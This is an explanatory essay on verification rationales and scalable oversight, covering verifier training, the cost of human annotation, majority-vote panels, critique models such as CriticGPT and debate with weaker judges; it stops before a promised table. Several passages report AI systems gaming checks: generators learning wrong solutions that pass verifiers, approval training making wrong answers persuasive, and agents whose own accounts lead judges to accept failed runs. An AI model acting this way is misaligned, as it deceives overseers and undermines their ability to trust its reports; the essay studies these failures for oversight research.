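# Why human-written explanations for checking AI solutions grow expensive as models outreason people, and what replaces them

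## What a verification rationale is and what it is used for

A verification rationale is a written explanation that checks a solution to a problem and leads to a judgement of whether it is right. A teacher's comments on homework are similar. In artificial intelligence, the solutions come from large language models, programs that learn from text and can work through problems in mathematics, science or code. Developers use rationales as examples to train other models to check solutions. People wrote the rationales for earlier systems, but models now solve problems that few people can, so it is doubtful how long people can keep writing rationales.

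A short problem from *Generative Verifiers* (2024), by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, illustrates the work involved. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He takes Netflix for 10 dollars, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off as a bundle. How much does he save? A language model answered that the bundle costs 80% of 10 dollars, which is 8, that Netflix brings the total to 18, and that Tim therefore saves 42 dollars.

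The arithmetic is correct, and the answer is wrong only because the word "each" was overlooked. Each service costs 10 dollars, so the two together cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it. Tim therefore pays 26 dollars and saves 34.

The least a checker can write about this solution is a verdict, which is a judgement such as "incorrect" or a score, with no explanation. Anyone with the answer key can give a verdict in a second by comparing 42 with 34, without reading the working.

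A step label, which judges one step instead of the whole solution, takes more effort. Here it would mark the third step, the price of the bundle, as the first wrong one. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 3,400 marked solutions, numbers the steps from 0 to n − 1 and defines the task as returning the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. It counts miscalculations, invalid deductions and missing justifications as errors. It stops at the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. Tim's next step, for example, correctly adds 10 and 8 to get 18, but one of those numbers is wrong, so two careful markers could disagree about whether the step is an error.

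A full rationale goes through everything. The one that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues print accepts the 60 dollars for cable and the 10 for Netflix, rejects the 8 for the bundle, and supplies the right calculation. It then carries the corrected figure through to 26 and 34, and ends with the verdict "No". Whoever writes this has to do the problem properly, find where the solution departs from it, and put the difference into words. (Without an answer key the order of effort is less tidy. Somebody who must decide from scratch whether 42 is right has already done most of the thinking that a rationale records.)

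Rationales can be faulty too. A checker might correctly reject Tim's sum but cite a mistake that isn't in it. Meta-verification means checking whether the flaws named in a rationale exist and whether they justify its verdict.

### Choosing solutions and rewarding them

The generator is the model that writes solutions. A verifier is a model that developers train to judge whether a solution is correct, and they use it both during and after the generator's training.

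After training, the usual method is best-of-N selection. The generator writes N solutions to the same problem, which differ because it picks its words partly at random, and the user receives the one the verifier scores highest. How much this helps depends on the verifier. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, drew eight solutions per problem from a small mathematics model on seven standard test sets. A perfect verifier would have reached 74.7% on average, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions had the right final answer. Taking the most common answer, without a verifier, gave 66.2%, and the best verifier they trained reached 69.3%. The gains can be larger on proofs. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, raised the share of correct proofs by OpenAI's o4-mini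 from 26% to 36% with standard selection methods, and to 47% with a method that ranked the candidates.

During training, the verifier is used for reinforcement learning. The generator attempts many problems, the verifier gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes attempts like those with high rewards more likely in future.

When the answer is known in advance, a simple program can replace the verifier. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual rule, which gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, regardless of the steps. Tim's 42 dollars would get a reward of 0. Training maximises the average reward over problems and attempts.

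### Scores alone, or reasons first

The older kind of verifier is a classifier that takes a problem and a solution and outputs r, an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The training loss is −log r for correct solutions and −log(1 − r) for incorrect ones, which pushes r towards 1 and 0 respectively. Each training example is a problem, a solution and a verdict. A program can produce the verdicts in bulk wherever there is an answer key.

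A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a solution before it gives a verdict. The question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" follows the reasoning, and the score is the probability the verifier assigns to "Yes" as the next word. Developers can also have it write several separate checks of the same solution and average the scores.

On Tim's problem, the score-only verifier gave the wrong solution 0.999, and the generative verifier gave it 0.0015. The first score is a near-certain false acceptance, meaning that the verifier judged a wrong solution to be correct. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method, so it is little evidence of how the two kinds of verifier compare on average, but it shows the mechanism clearly. The generative verifier writes that the bundle costs 16 dollars before it predicts the verdict, so the text it predicts from contains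 the conflict with the solution's figure of 8.

The expense is in the training data. The model learns to write checks by imitating written ones, so each example needs a rationale between the solution and the verdict. An answer key doesn't contain rationales, so a person or a model has to write them (those written by a model are called synthetic rationales). Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues used synthetic rationales from a model that was given a reference solution, meaning one known to reach the right answer. Developers can also skip the training and instruct a general-purpose model to mark solutions. In the same 2024 experiments, this worked less well than a trained verifier, even though the general-purpose model was more capable.

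### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Rationales are useful even for problems that have an answer key, because a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model, asked for 15% of 80, multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12. The answer is correct, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is actually 16.

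How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) tested Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. (In their title, "rationale" means the solution's own reasoning, not a check on it.) The model got the right answer in 59% of its solutions. GPT-4 served as the judge (the person or model whose verdict counts as final) and found valid reasoning in only 19% of those correct-answer solutions, so about one in nine of all solutions had both a right answer and valid reasoning.

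I would not apply the 19% to other settings, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right. The judge was also a model. Kawabata and Sugawara labelled 100 samples by hand and found good but imperfect agreement with it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also report that right answers from flawed reasoning are rare on DROP, a set of reading questions that require arithmetic.

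They also tested verifiers, giving each one five candidate solutions per question: one sound, two with the right answer but bad reasoning, and two with the wrong answer. On StrategyQA, a verifier trained only on whether final answers were correct chose the sound solution 30% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick.

The evidence is better for mathematics, where Zheng and colleagues had human experts mark solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. A correct final answer is therefore the weakest evidence of correct reasoning on the hardest problems.

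Those were models of 2024, and stronger ones have narrowed the gap, though unevenly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study in which Mahdavi and colleagues manually analyzed 455 olympiad problems and found that only 12.5% of the correct final answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a valid proof as well as a correct answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost just 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 GPT-5.5 was scoring 97% on AIME and HMMT, two American school contests with short final answers, so these contests are useless for telling the best models apart. Even so, in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues also checked every solution with a matching answer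 for completeness, to remove "incomplete or lucky" ones.

In reinforcement learning, a lucky answer earns the full reward, and the faulty steps that led to it become more likely. But *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that final-answer rewards lead a model to the correct steps if those steps give it a sufficient advantage in reaching the answer. If the starting model is poor, the correct steps may not give it that advantage, and training can settle on worse ones. In the experiments in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), rewarding outcomes alone also did not reliably produce reasoning from which another model could work out the answer. And many of the hardest tasks in mathematics ask for a proof, which often has no final answer to check.

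### The claim about human-written rationales

Somebody has to check the reasoning and, for a generative verifier, write down what they found. In 2024, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues wrote that checking solutions with human-written rationales "can become increasingly expensive and challenging as LLMs surpass human reasoning abilities". They gave this prediction as their reason for trying synthetic rationales, but offered no measurements of cost or human error to support it. The mathematics problems they trained on were at grade-school level, which almost any adult can mark.

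It also combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that correct rationales become more expensive, because each takes longer to write or needs a scarcer expert, though a developer with enough money can carry on. The second is that eventually nobody available can tell a sound solution from a subtly unsound one, so spending more only produces more wrong rationales. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) draws much the same distinction. It classes mistakes that people make through limited time, attention or care as tractable, and poor judgements that persist even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental.

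In principle, giving checkers more time can show whether they lack time or ability. If their verdicts improve, they lacked time. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a check that would take a specialist a year is possible but still useless to a developer who needs thousands of them.

People may still be able to check solutions after models overtake them at solving problems, because checking is often easier than solving. A reader who would never have found a proof may still be able to follow it line by line. People's reasoning abilities also vary widely. A problem can be too hard for all the annotators a company can hire in large numbers but routine for a few hundred specialists, so the cost of human-written explanations can rise steeply long before problems become too hard for anyone to check.

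Both halves of the claim belong to an older problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI reliably when it can do things its supervisors cannot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats it mainly as a problem of limited budget. The best measure of an office-cleaning robot might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has time to do that for every training example, so trainers use cheaper signals such as visible dirt on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. This supervision includes labels, reward signals and critiques, which are texts that point out flaws in a solution to help someone else judge it. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field,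 lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that human oversight will stay expensive even if new techniques make it possible to oversee very powerful models. Its remedy is to delegate most of the checking to cheaper AI judges, which will be less accurate than the human oversight they replace and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

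## What human checking costs, and why the cost rises with model ability

Companies seldom publish what they pay people to check model solutions, but three research projects, from 2022, 2023 and 2026, describe whom they recruited, what they asked for and how much of the work they discarded. Although none was designed to establish a price, these details show roughly where the money goes and which costs grow as models improve.

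### Three annotation projects

DeepMind's project had the easiest material, grade-school word problems like the one about Tim's cable bill. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark a language model's solutions to these problems. Each annotator saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and identified the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before that one counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so a single judgement labelled the whole solution.

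Most applicants still failed the entrance test. It consisted of four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed about the first mistake, and candidates had to get at least three right. Only 21 of 91 people joined the pool. The researchers then gave a fifth of the problems to two annotators each and dropped anyone who agreed with colleagues less than 75% of the time. Four of the 21 went, and 21% of the labelled data went with them, which cut the set from 675 problems to 530. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. (That figure is slightly flattering, because the researchers had used the same doubly marked problems to decide whom to drop.)

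Those were problems that the model usually got wrong. When annotators marked solutions whose final answer was right, agreement fell to 87% and Cohen's kappa fell from 0.915 to 0.34. Kappa is more informative here because nearly all of these solutions looked fine, so two people flagging them at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to mistakes being subtler in these solutions than in those with a wrong answer, which usually contain a fairly clear-cut mistake.

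Their results for individual models point the same way. For a model trained to imitate human solutions, with the final answer chosen by majority vote, both markers flagged 4.8% of the right-answer solutions and at least one marker flagged 18.0%. For the model with the fewest reasoning errors, both markers flagged 0.0% and at least one flagged 6.8%. With about 200 solutions per model, the zero is a rough estimate, but it suggests that as models improve and real mistakes become rare, the markers' own mistakes make up a growing share of what they flag. In one printed example, an annotator rejected a solution because it had a blank step before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

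OpenAI collected similar labels on harder problems and at a much larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a set of human labels on the steps of solutions that a GPT-4-based generator wrote for competition problems from MATH. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to steer them towards one route. Before the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the later work to catch anyone whose quality slipped.

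The project produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the test questions and the steps that labellers couldn't complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained, an average of nearly 11 per solution.

Lightman and colleagues report no wages or hours, but they clearly tried to economise on labelling. They abandoned their first format after about 5% of the data, partly because labellers were spending so much time on long, uninteresting solutions. They then worked in ten rounds. In each round, the current verifier scored a batch of solutions, and the labellers mostly received those that scored highly but had wrong final answers. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new labels. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. A large verifier supplied the labels in that simulation, because repeating the comparison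 with people would have cost too much.

The third project comes closest to collecting rationales. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, asked people to judge recordings of AI agents operating a computer. A recording contains screenshots, actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and can run to 100 steps. Three annotators judged each recording independently and had to write out their reasons. This was meant to discourage snap judgements and to give senior reviewers something to work from when annotators disagreed. The annotators were six graduate students in computer science, and the reviewers were three experienced researchers.

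All the annotators agreed on 75% of the 1,128 recordings. Two senior reviewers settled the verdicts on the other 282 through discussion. The team discarded 109 recordings for quality problems and kept 1,019. A further review of 373 candidates for a "hard" subset found 18 that still had the wrong label.

All of this took roughly 800 hours, or 43 minutes of skilled labour per recording and 47 minutes per recording kept. Much of that time went to repetition, since even if the first round of annotation had used all 800 hours, its 3,384 judgements would have averaged only 14 minutes each.

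| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Grade-school word problems | Competition mathematics | Computer tasks of up to 100 steps |
| Help given to checkers | Reference solution | Final answer only | Neither |
| What checkers produced | First wrong step | A label for each step up to the first wrong one | Verdict and written reasons |
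| Checkers per item | One, or two for a fifth of problems | Not reported | Three, plus two reviewers for a quarter of items |
| Kept | 530 of 675 problems | About 75,000 of 101,599 solutions | 1,019 of 1,128 recordings |
| Total hours | Not reported | Not reported | About 800 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to count as a measured trend, but it does show annotators losing the help of a reference solution. The school problems already had written solutions, but nobody could give an annotator the correct recording of an open-ended computer task.

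### A formula for the cost

The cost of one usable rationale is

cost = (w × h × k) / s

where w is the hourly wage, h is the hours each checker spends on an item, k is the number of checkers per item and s is the share of items that survive quality control. For OSReward, h × k is 0.71 hours and s is 0.90, which gives the 47 minutes. The formula leaves out fixed costs such as testing 91 people to find 21.

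The best available wage and time figures come from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which estimates the cost of hiring a qualified person to solve one problem from each of several standard test sets.

| Test set | Hourly rate | Minutes per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | $33–55 | 3.7 | $2–3.50 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | $35–60 | 12 | $7–12 |
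| AIME (a harder school contest) | $45–100 | 12 | $9–20 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | $100 | 35 | $58 |

At the upper end of each range, the cost rises about seventeenfold from the first row to the last. Most of that increase comes from the time, which grows more than ninefold, while the wage less than doubles.

These rough estimates cover only the cost of solving. The 12 minutes come from contest rules. The 35 minutes are the time skilled non-experts spent on GPQA questions, so the $58 combines an expert's wage with a non-expert's time. An expert might well be quicker, but would then need extra time to write the rationale.

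Suppose a developer wants GPQA-level rationales from three checkers per item and keeps 90% of the items, as in OSReward. Each usable item costs $58 × 3 / 0.9, or about $193, so 10,000 items cost $1.9 million. The same design for grade-school problems costs under $12 an item, or about $117,000 for 10,000. A large company can afford either sum, but generating the solutions costs far less. In the same study, OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, cost about 25 cents per attempt on GPQA-Diamond and got 74% right.

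### Why every factor moves at once

Better models raise the cost through several parts of the formula at once, and the effects multiply. If wages, hours and the number of checkers all double while the survival rate halves, the cost rises sixteenfold.

Checking takes more hours as models improve because they attempt longer and less familiar work, and because the checker gets less help with it. In OSReward, for example, failed runs were markedly longer than successful ones, so the recordings that most needed careful reading also took the longest to read.

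Checkers' wages rise as problems get harder because fewer people qualify. Any literate adult might apply to mark school sums, though even for that work, three in four applicants were turned down. Few people could replace the experts who scored proofs for the Chinese company DeepSeek, and fewer still could referee an AI's proof of a research problem. If those few people have other work, the obstacle may be their availability rather than the wage.

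The remaining errors also become harder to see. A better generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of the mistakes in its wrong solutions are ones that two competent people will disagree about. Developers can respond by adding checkers, which raises k, or by discarding disputed items, which lowers s. But the disputed items are often the ones a verifier most needs to learn from. Sun and colleagues kept their disputed recordings, which make up most of their hard subset. The best AI judge they tested scored 89.7% on the full set and 69.7% on that subset.

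Labels can also become outdated. A verifier learns from the mistakes of the generator that wrote its training solutions, and a new generator makes different ones. If developers have to relabel for every new generator, they pay the full labeling cost each time. How often they have to is less clear. OpenAI retrained its verifier ten times, on the assumption that fresh examples are worth paying for. But Uesato and colleagues, who trained a generator in repeated rounds after it had learned to imitate human solutions, found in preliminary tests that a fixed verifier did about as well as one retrained each round, which they called somewhat surprising. They tested this on grade-school mathematics, where a generator has limited scope to make new kinds of mistakes.

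PRM800K has also aged. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a verifier trained on PRM800K's human labels scores 57.5% on ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution. The paper's own verifier, trained on labels written by a model, scores 75.0%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PRM800K's age, because Duan and colleagues also selected their verifier's training solutions from more than a million, but it does show that human labels now compete with labels written by models. Duan and colleagues call step-level annotation "prohibitively expensive" and add that labelling by models is expensive too, because models reason for longer about harder problems.

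By 2026 some developers had reduced the human work to a small audit. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a model labelled the steps of a search-and-answer system. The researchers marked 50 of the system's runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) describes a similar check in software testing, where people reviewed 450 step labels and corrected 46. An audit of this size costs almost nothing compared with PRM800K. Developers can use it to estimate how often the labels are wrong, if the auditors are right, but it corrects only the labels the auditors review.

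### An economic model of checking

Some economists expect this pattern far beyond AI training. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as machines do more of the work, the limit on growth will be people's capacity to verify it. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying it is

c = w(S) × t / S

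where S is the checker's stock of experience, w(S) is the wage that such experience commands, and t is the feedback delay, meaning the time until the truth about the outcome emerges. The delay is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can foresee a result without waiting for it. When verification costs more than anyone will pay, they predict, firms will deploy the work unchecked.

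The argument for rising costs depends on how fast wages grow with experience. If the wage w is proportional to experience S raised to the power ζ, the cost of a check is proportional to S raised to the power ζ − 1. Suppose ζ is 1.5. An expert with four times a colleague's experience then earns eight times as much and works four times as fast, so each check costs twice as much. If ζ is 0.5, the same expert earns twice as much and each check costs half as much. Catalini and colleagues call the first case "verification cost disease". They treat it as a possibility and don't estimate ζ. Elsewhere in the same work they hold wages fixed, so more experience always makes checking cheaper.

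Results on GPQA, a set of science questions, suggest that an expert is better value than a non-expert on a given hard task. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which summarises GPQA's testing, people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting flaws that the experts identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. An expert at $100 an hour costs two or three times as much as a mathematics tutor, but probably no amount of the tutor's time would make up for the missing expertise. Costs rise here because the tasks have become hard enough that only experts are useful, which can happen whatever the value of ζ.

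The feedback delay also applies better to some kinds of work than to others. No outside event will expose a gap in a proof, so someone has to find it by reading. For mathematical rationales, t / S is therefore best understood as the hours an expert needs to read and think, and the model's formula simplifies to w × h.

Their forecast about the supply of experts is more original. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer experts later. Those who remain produce training data for their own replacements whenever they check something or write rationales for a verifier. Both effects follow from the assumptions of the model, which contains no data on how quickly either would happen.

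The formula for c doesn't allow for error. It assumes a checker who may be slow or expensive but who eventually gets the verdict right. Under that assumption, checking can become unaffordable, but its cost is finite as long as the delay is finite.

### When more checkers stop helping

Real checkers are sometimes wrong, and the usual remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose that each of n checkers, with n odd, is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every i from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

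C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers out of n. With three checkers at p = 0.9, this is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. The table gives the smallest panel that reaches 95%, and what it would cost at $58 per checker.

| Each checker is right | Checkers needed for 95% | Reliability of that panel | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 3 | 97.2% | $174 |
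| 80% | 7 | 96.7% | $406 |
| 70% | 17 | 96.0% | $986 |
| 60% | 67 | 95.2% | $3,886 |
| 50% | No number is enough | 50% | None |

(Panels of 15 and 65 nearly suffice in the third and fourth rows. They reach 94.999% and 94.9%.)

When each checker's accuracy p is just above one half, the required panel size n is roughly 2.7 × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)², so halving the margin over 50% quadruples the panel. At 55% accuracy, the panel needs about 270 people, and at 51% about 6,800. At 50%, the votes carry no information, so no panel is large enough. Below 50%, adding people makes the verdict less likely to be right. A panel of 67 checkers who are each right 40% of the time reaches the right verdict about 5% of the time.

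Human checking can go suddenly from expensive to impossible. A fall in checkers' accuracy from 90% to 80% roughly doubles the cost, but after a fall from 60% to 50%, no amount of spending is enough.

How often experts judge solutions correctly is uncertain, because the GPQA figures measure how often people choose the right answer from four options. If experts judged other people's solutions correctly as often as they answered the questions correctly, the panel would need 29 members at 65% and 11 at 74%, or about $1,700 and $640 per item. Their verdicts might be more reliable, since a yes-or-no judgement leaves fewer ways to be wrong. *Cost-of-Pass* assumes in its cost estimates that a qualified expert is almost always right. GPQA-Diamond can't be used to test this assumption, because it includes only questions that both expert validators answered correctly.

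Erol and colleagues do allow for mistakes by defining the cost of a correct solution as C/R, where C is the cost of an attempt and R is the chance that it succeeds. An expert who costs $58 and is right 65% of the time would cost $89 per correct answer. But dividing by R only makes sense if someone can recognise the successful attempt, and a developer who is paying for checks can't assume that.

Shared mistakes make the result much worse, because the calculation assumes that checkers err independently. Suppose checkers are right 80% of the time on average, but one solution in ten contains a trap that fools all of them, and they are right 89% of the time on the rest. Seven independent checkers would reach 96.7%, but these seven reach only 89.6%, and adding more can't get them past 90%. People who studied the same textbooks, or who trust a confident tone, could easily fall for the same traps.

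It is hard to measure how many traps human checkers share, because a mistake that everyone makes looks like agreement. There is better evidence about AI judges. Sun and colleagues found that the top models tended to fail on the same hard recordings, and a majority vote among the best three beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point. Judges accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones, apparently because they relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. Removing that account and the list of actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the screenshots altered only 5–7%. The finding that at least one judge was right on 99% of recordings is less encouraging than it sounds, because a pool with both strict and lenient judges nearly always includes one that is right, whether the run succeeded or failed.

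Majority voting is a crude way to combine judgements, though, because it ignores reasons. Suppose that each checker has only a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong solution, but that everybody can see the flaw once someone points it out. Then the probability that at least one of 14 independent checkers finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or more than 95%, even though a majority vote would almost always accept the solution. OSReward's senior reviewers used a similar approach when they read the written reasons and discussed each case. Written reasons can therefore help a panel catch errors that voting would miss, but only if people can tell a real flaw from an imagined one when somebody shows it to them.

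### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking a solution usually takes less effort than finding it, so one could object that these prices are too high. Multiplying two large primes to confirm a factorisation takes moments, while finding the factors may take years. Substituting a proposed root into its equation shows whether it is correct. Catalini and colleagues give protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples of "easy verification", where people can confirm a result without understanding how the machine reached it.

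These cases all have a test that is short, reliable and independent of the solver's reasoning. In school and competition mathematics, the final answer provides that test, which is why a program could select wrong solutions for OpenAI's labellers. For a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks every step. A proof in ordinary prose has no such test, so someone has to follow the argument and fill in any steps it skips, which can be as hard as finding them was originally.

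Accepting a solution also usually takes more work than rejecting one. Lightman and colleagues observe that, without an easily checked answer, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake. A checker who finds a real mistake can stop there and reject the solution, but has to check every step to accept it. If a checker judges each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, the chance of judging every step correctly is 90% for a 10-step solution and 37% for a 100-step one. To reach 95% on the longer solution, the checker would need to be right on 99.95% of steps. As models write longer solutions, a checker whose skill hasn't changed becomes less reliable.

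Checking some tasks requires facts that the solution doesn't contain. For example, an agent may report that it saved a file and end with a screenshot that looks right, even though the file is in the wrong folder. The hard recordings in OSReward were often like this. They looked like completed tasks, and Sun and colleagues say they briefly fooled even trained annotators.

People can also fail to recognise a correct answer when they see it. Each question in GPQA, a multiple-choice test, lists the correct answer with three wrong ones, yet skilled non-experts with web access did little better than chance. They had no worked solutions to read, which might have helped them, but might also have misled them if the wrong options had come with fluent arguments too.

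Training can erode any advantage that checkers start with. A generator rewarded for passing a check can learn to write wrong solutions that the checker misses. OpenAI's labellers faced similar solutions because the researchers deliberately sent them the wrong ones that the current verifier rated highest. Training a model on people's approval can likewise make its wrong answers more persuasive to them. Checking an honest attempt may then remain easier than solving the problem, while the solutions that training has favoured are still too hard to check.

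## Model-written critiques that help a weaker judge

People can do less of the work if a model searches for flaws in a solution and a person decides whether each one is real. This should be easier than finding the flaws. As with the panel of 14 checkers, it works only if people can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

### Critics for human judges

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to critique summaries. Labellers then looked for flaws in the summaries with or without the model's help. They could use one of its critiques as written, edit it, or write a new one.

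With the model's critiques to help them, labellers reported more flaws at every level of severity, including critical ones. Minor flaws increased most, and omissions increased more than inaccuracies. The number of model critiques they used was about the same as the number of flaws they found without help. Those critiques made up most of what they wrote, so the total number of flaws they reported must have increased to less than about double.

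Labellers took slightly longer with the model's help because they had more critiques to write, so a developer would find more flaws for roughly the same wages. Labellers also gave lower ratings with help. It is hard to tell whether their ratings became more accurate or merely harsher, because summaries have no correct ratings to compare them with.

Labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. This is weak evidence of how often the model invented flaws, since a labeller who thought a flaw was imaginary would presumably leave the critique out instead of editing it. The critic's skill also still came from people, because Saunders and colleagues had trained it on data from the same pool of labellers. In effect, it reproduced the labellers' own habits of criticism.

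They also found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to critique, but were better critics themselves. A person helped by a critic can keep up with better generators as long as critics improve at least as fast as the work gets harder to critique, but otherwise falls behind.

Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people's preferences between outputs supply the reward, so the human work included judging critiques, which is quicker than writing them.

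On code with a language model's naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases. They also found that it caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. CriticGPT also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although it was trained on code and most of those tasks didn't involve code. That count doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows that the human raters had missed many mistakes.

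CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug can lead a reviewer into a mistake they might otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Their main contribution was thus to filter the critic's claims, a manual form of the meta-verification that DeepSeek later trained a model to do. The 63% preference is weaker evidence than the bug counts, because evaluators might like a critique that sounds thorough, and this kind of training rewards whatever they like.

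Invented flaws do more damage as generators improve. Suppose a critic finds the flaw in 80% of wrong solutions and invents one in 20% of right solutions. If 40 solutions in 100 are wrong, it flags 32 wrong solutions and 12 right ones. If only 10 are wrong, the same critic flags 8 wrong solutions and 18 right ones, so a judge who always believes it rejects more right solutions than wrong ones. For the critic to stay useful, it would have to invent flaws less often as real ones became rarer, or the judge would have to spend more time checking each reported flaw.

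### A stronger model before a weaker judge

With enough care, the labellers and contractors could probably have judged most of this material unaided. Scalable oversight is about harder cases, where the judge is less capable than the generator. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied such cases by using a weaker model as the judge. Their tasks had answer keys, which they hid from the judge and used to count its mistakes.

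The method is a form of debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Models argue in front of a judge, in the hope that one will expose another's mistakes. Earlier results were mixed. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when a weak judge could see everything. A judge of solutions can usually see the problem and the whole solution, so a critic has no extra evidence to reveal and can help only by checking the solution better than the judge can.

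Elasky and colleagues compared two arrangements. In consultancy, the stronger model writes a solution and argues for it over two rounds before the judge gives a verdict. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, which decides whether it agrees with the solution before the speeches begin. The solution writer and critic then speak at the same time in each of two rounds. Some earlier experiments had forced models to defend answers they would not have chosen, which can make consultancy look worse than it is.

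The programming tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, a collection with test cases that show whether a program works. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, a solver works out the rule behind some coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A solution counts as correct only if it matches the hidden answer grid exactly.

The results are in macro-F1, a score that penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is

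F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of solutions that the judge rightly gave that verdict, b is the number that it wrongly gave that verdict, and c is the number that should have had the verdict but didn't get it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so both verdicts count equally even if most solutions are correct.

Suppose that 74 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74%, but its F1 is 85% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect", so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is about 43%. A judge that rejects 10 of the 26 wrong solutions and 2 of the right ones has an accuracy of 82% and a macro-F1 of about 71%. If it catches 7 more wrong solutions and makes no new mistakes, its accuracy rises to 89% and its macro-F1 to 84%.

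The table shows the five pairings, with the solve rate of each model working alone. The last column shows how often the judge worked something out for itself before reaching a correct verdict, with consultancy first and debate second.

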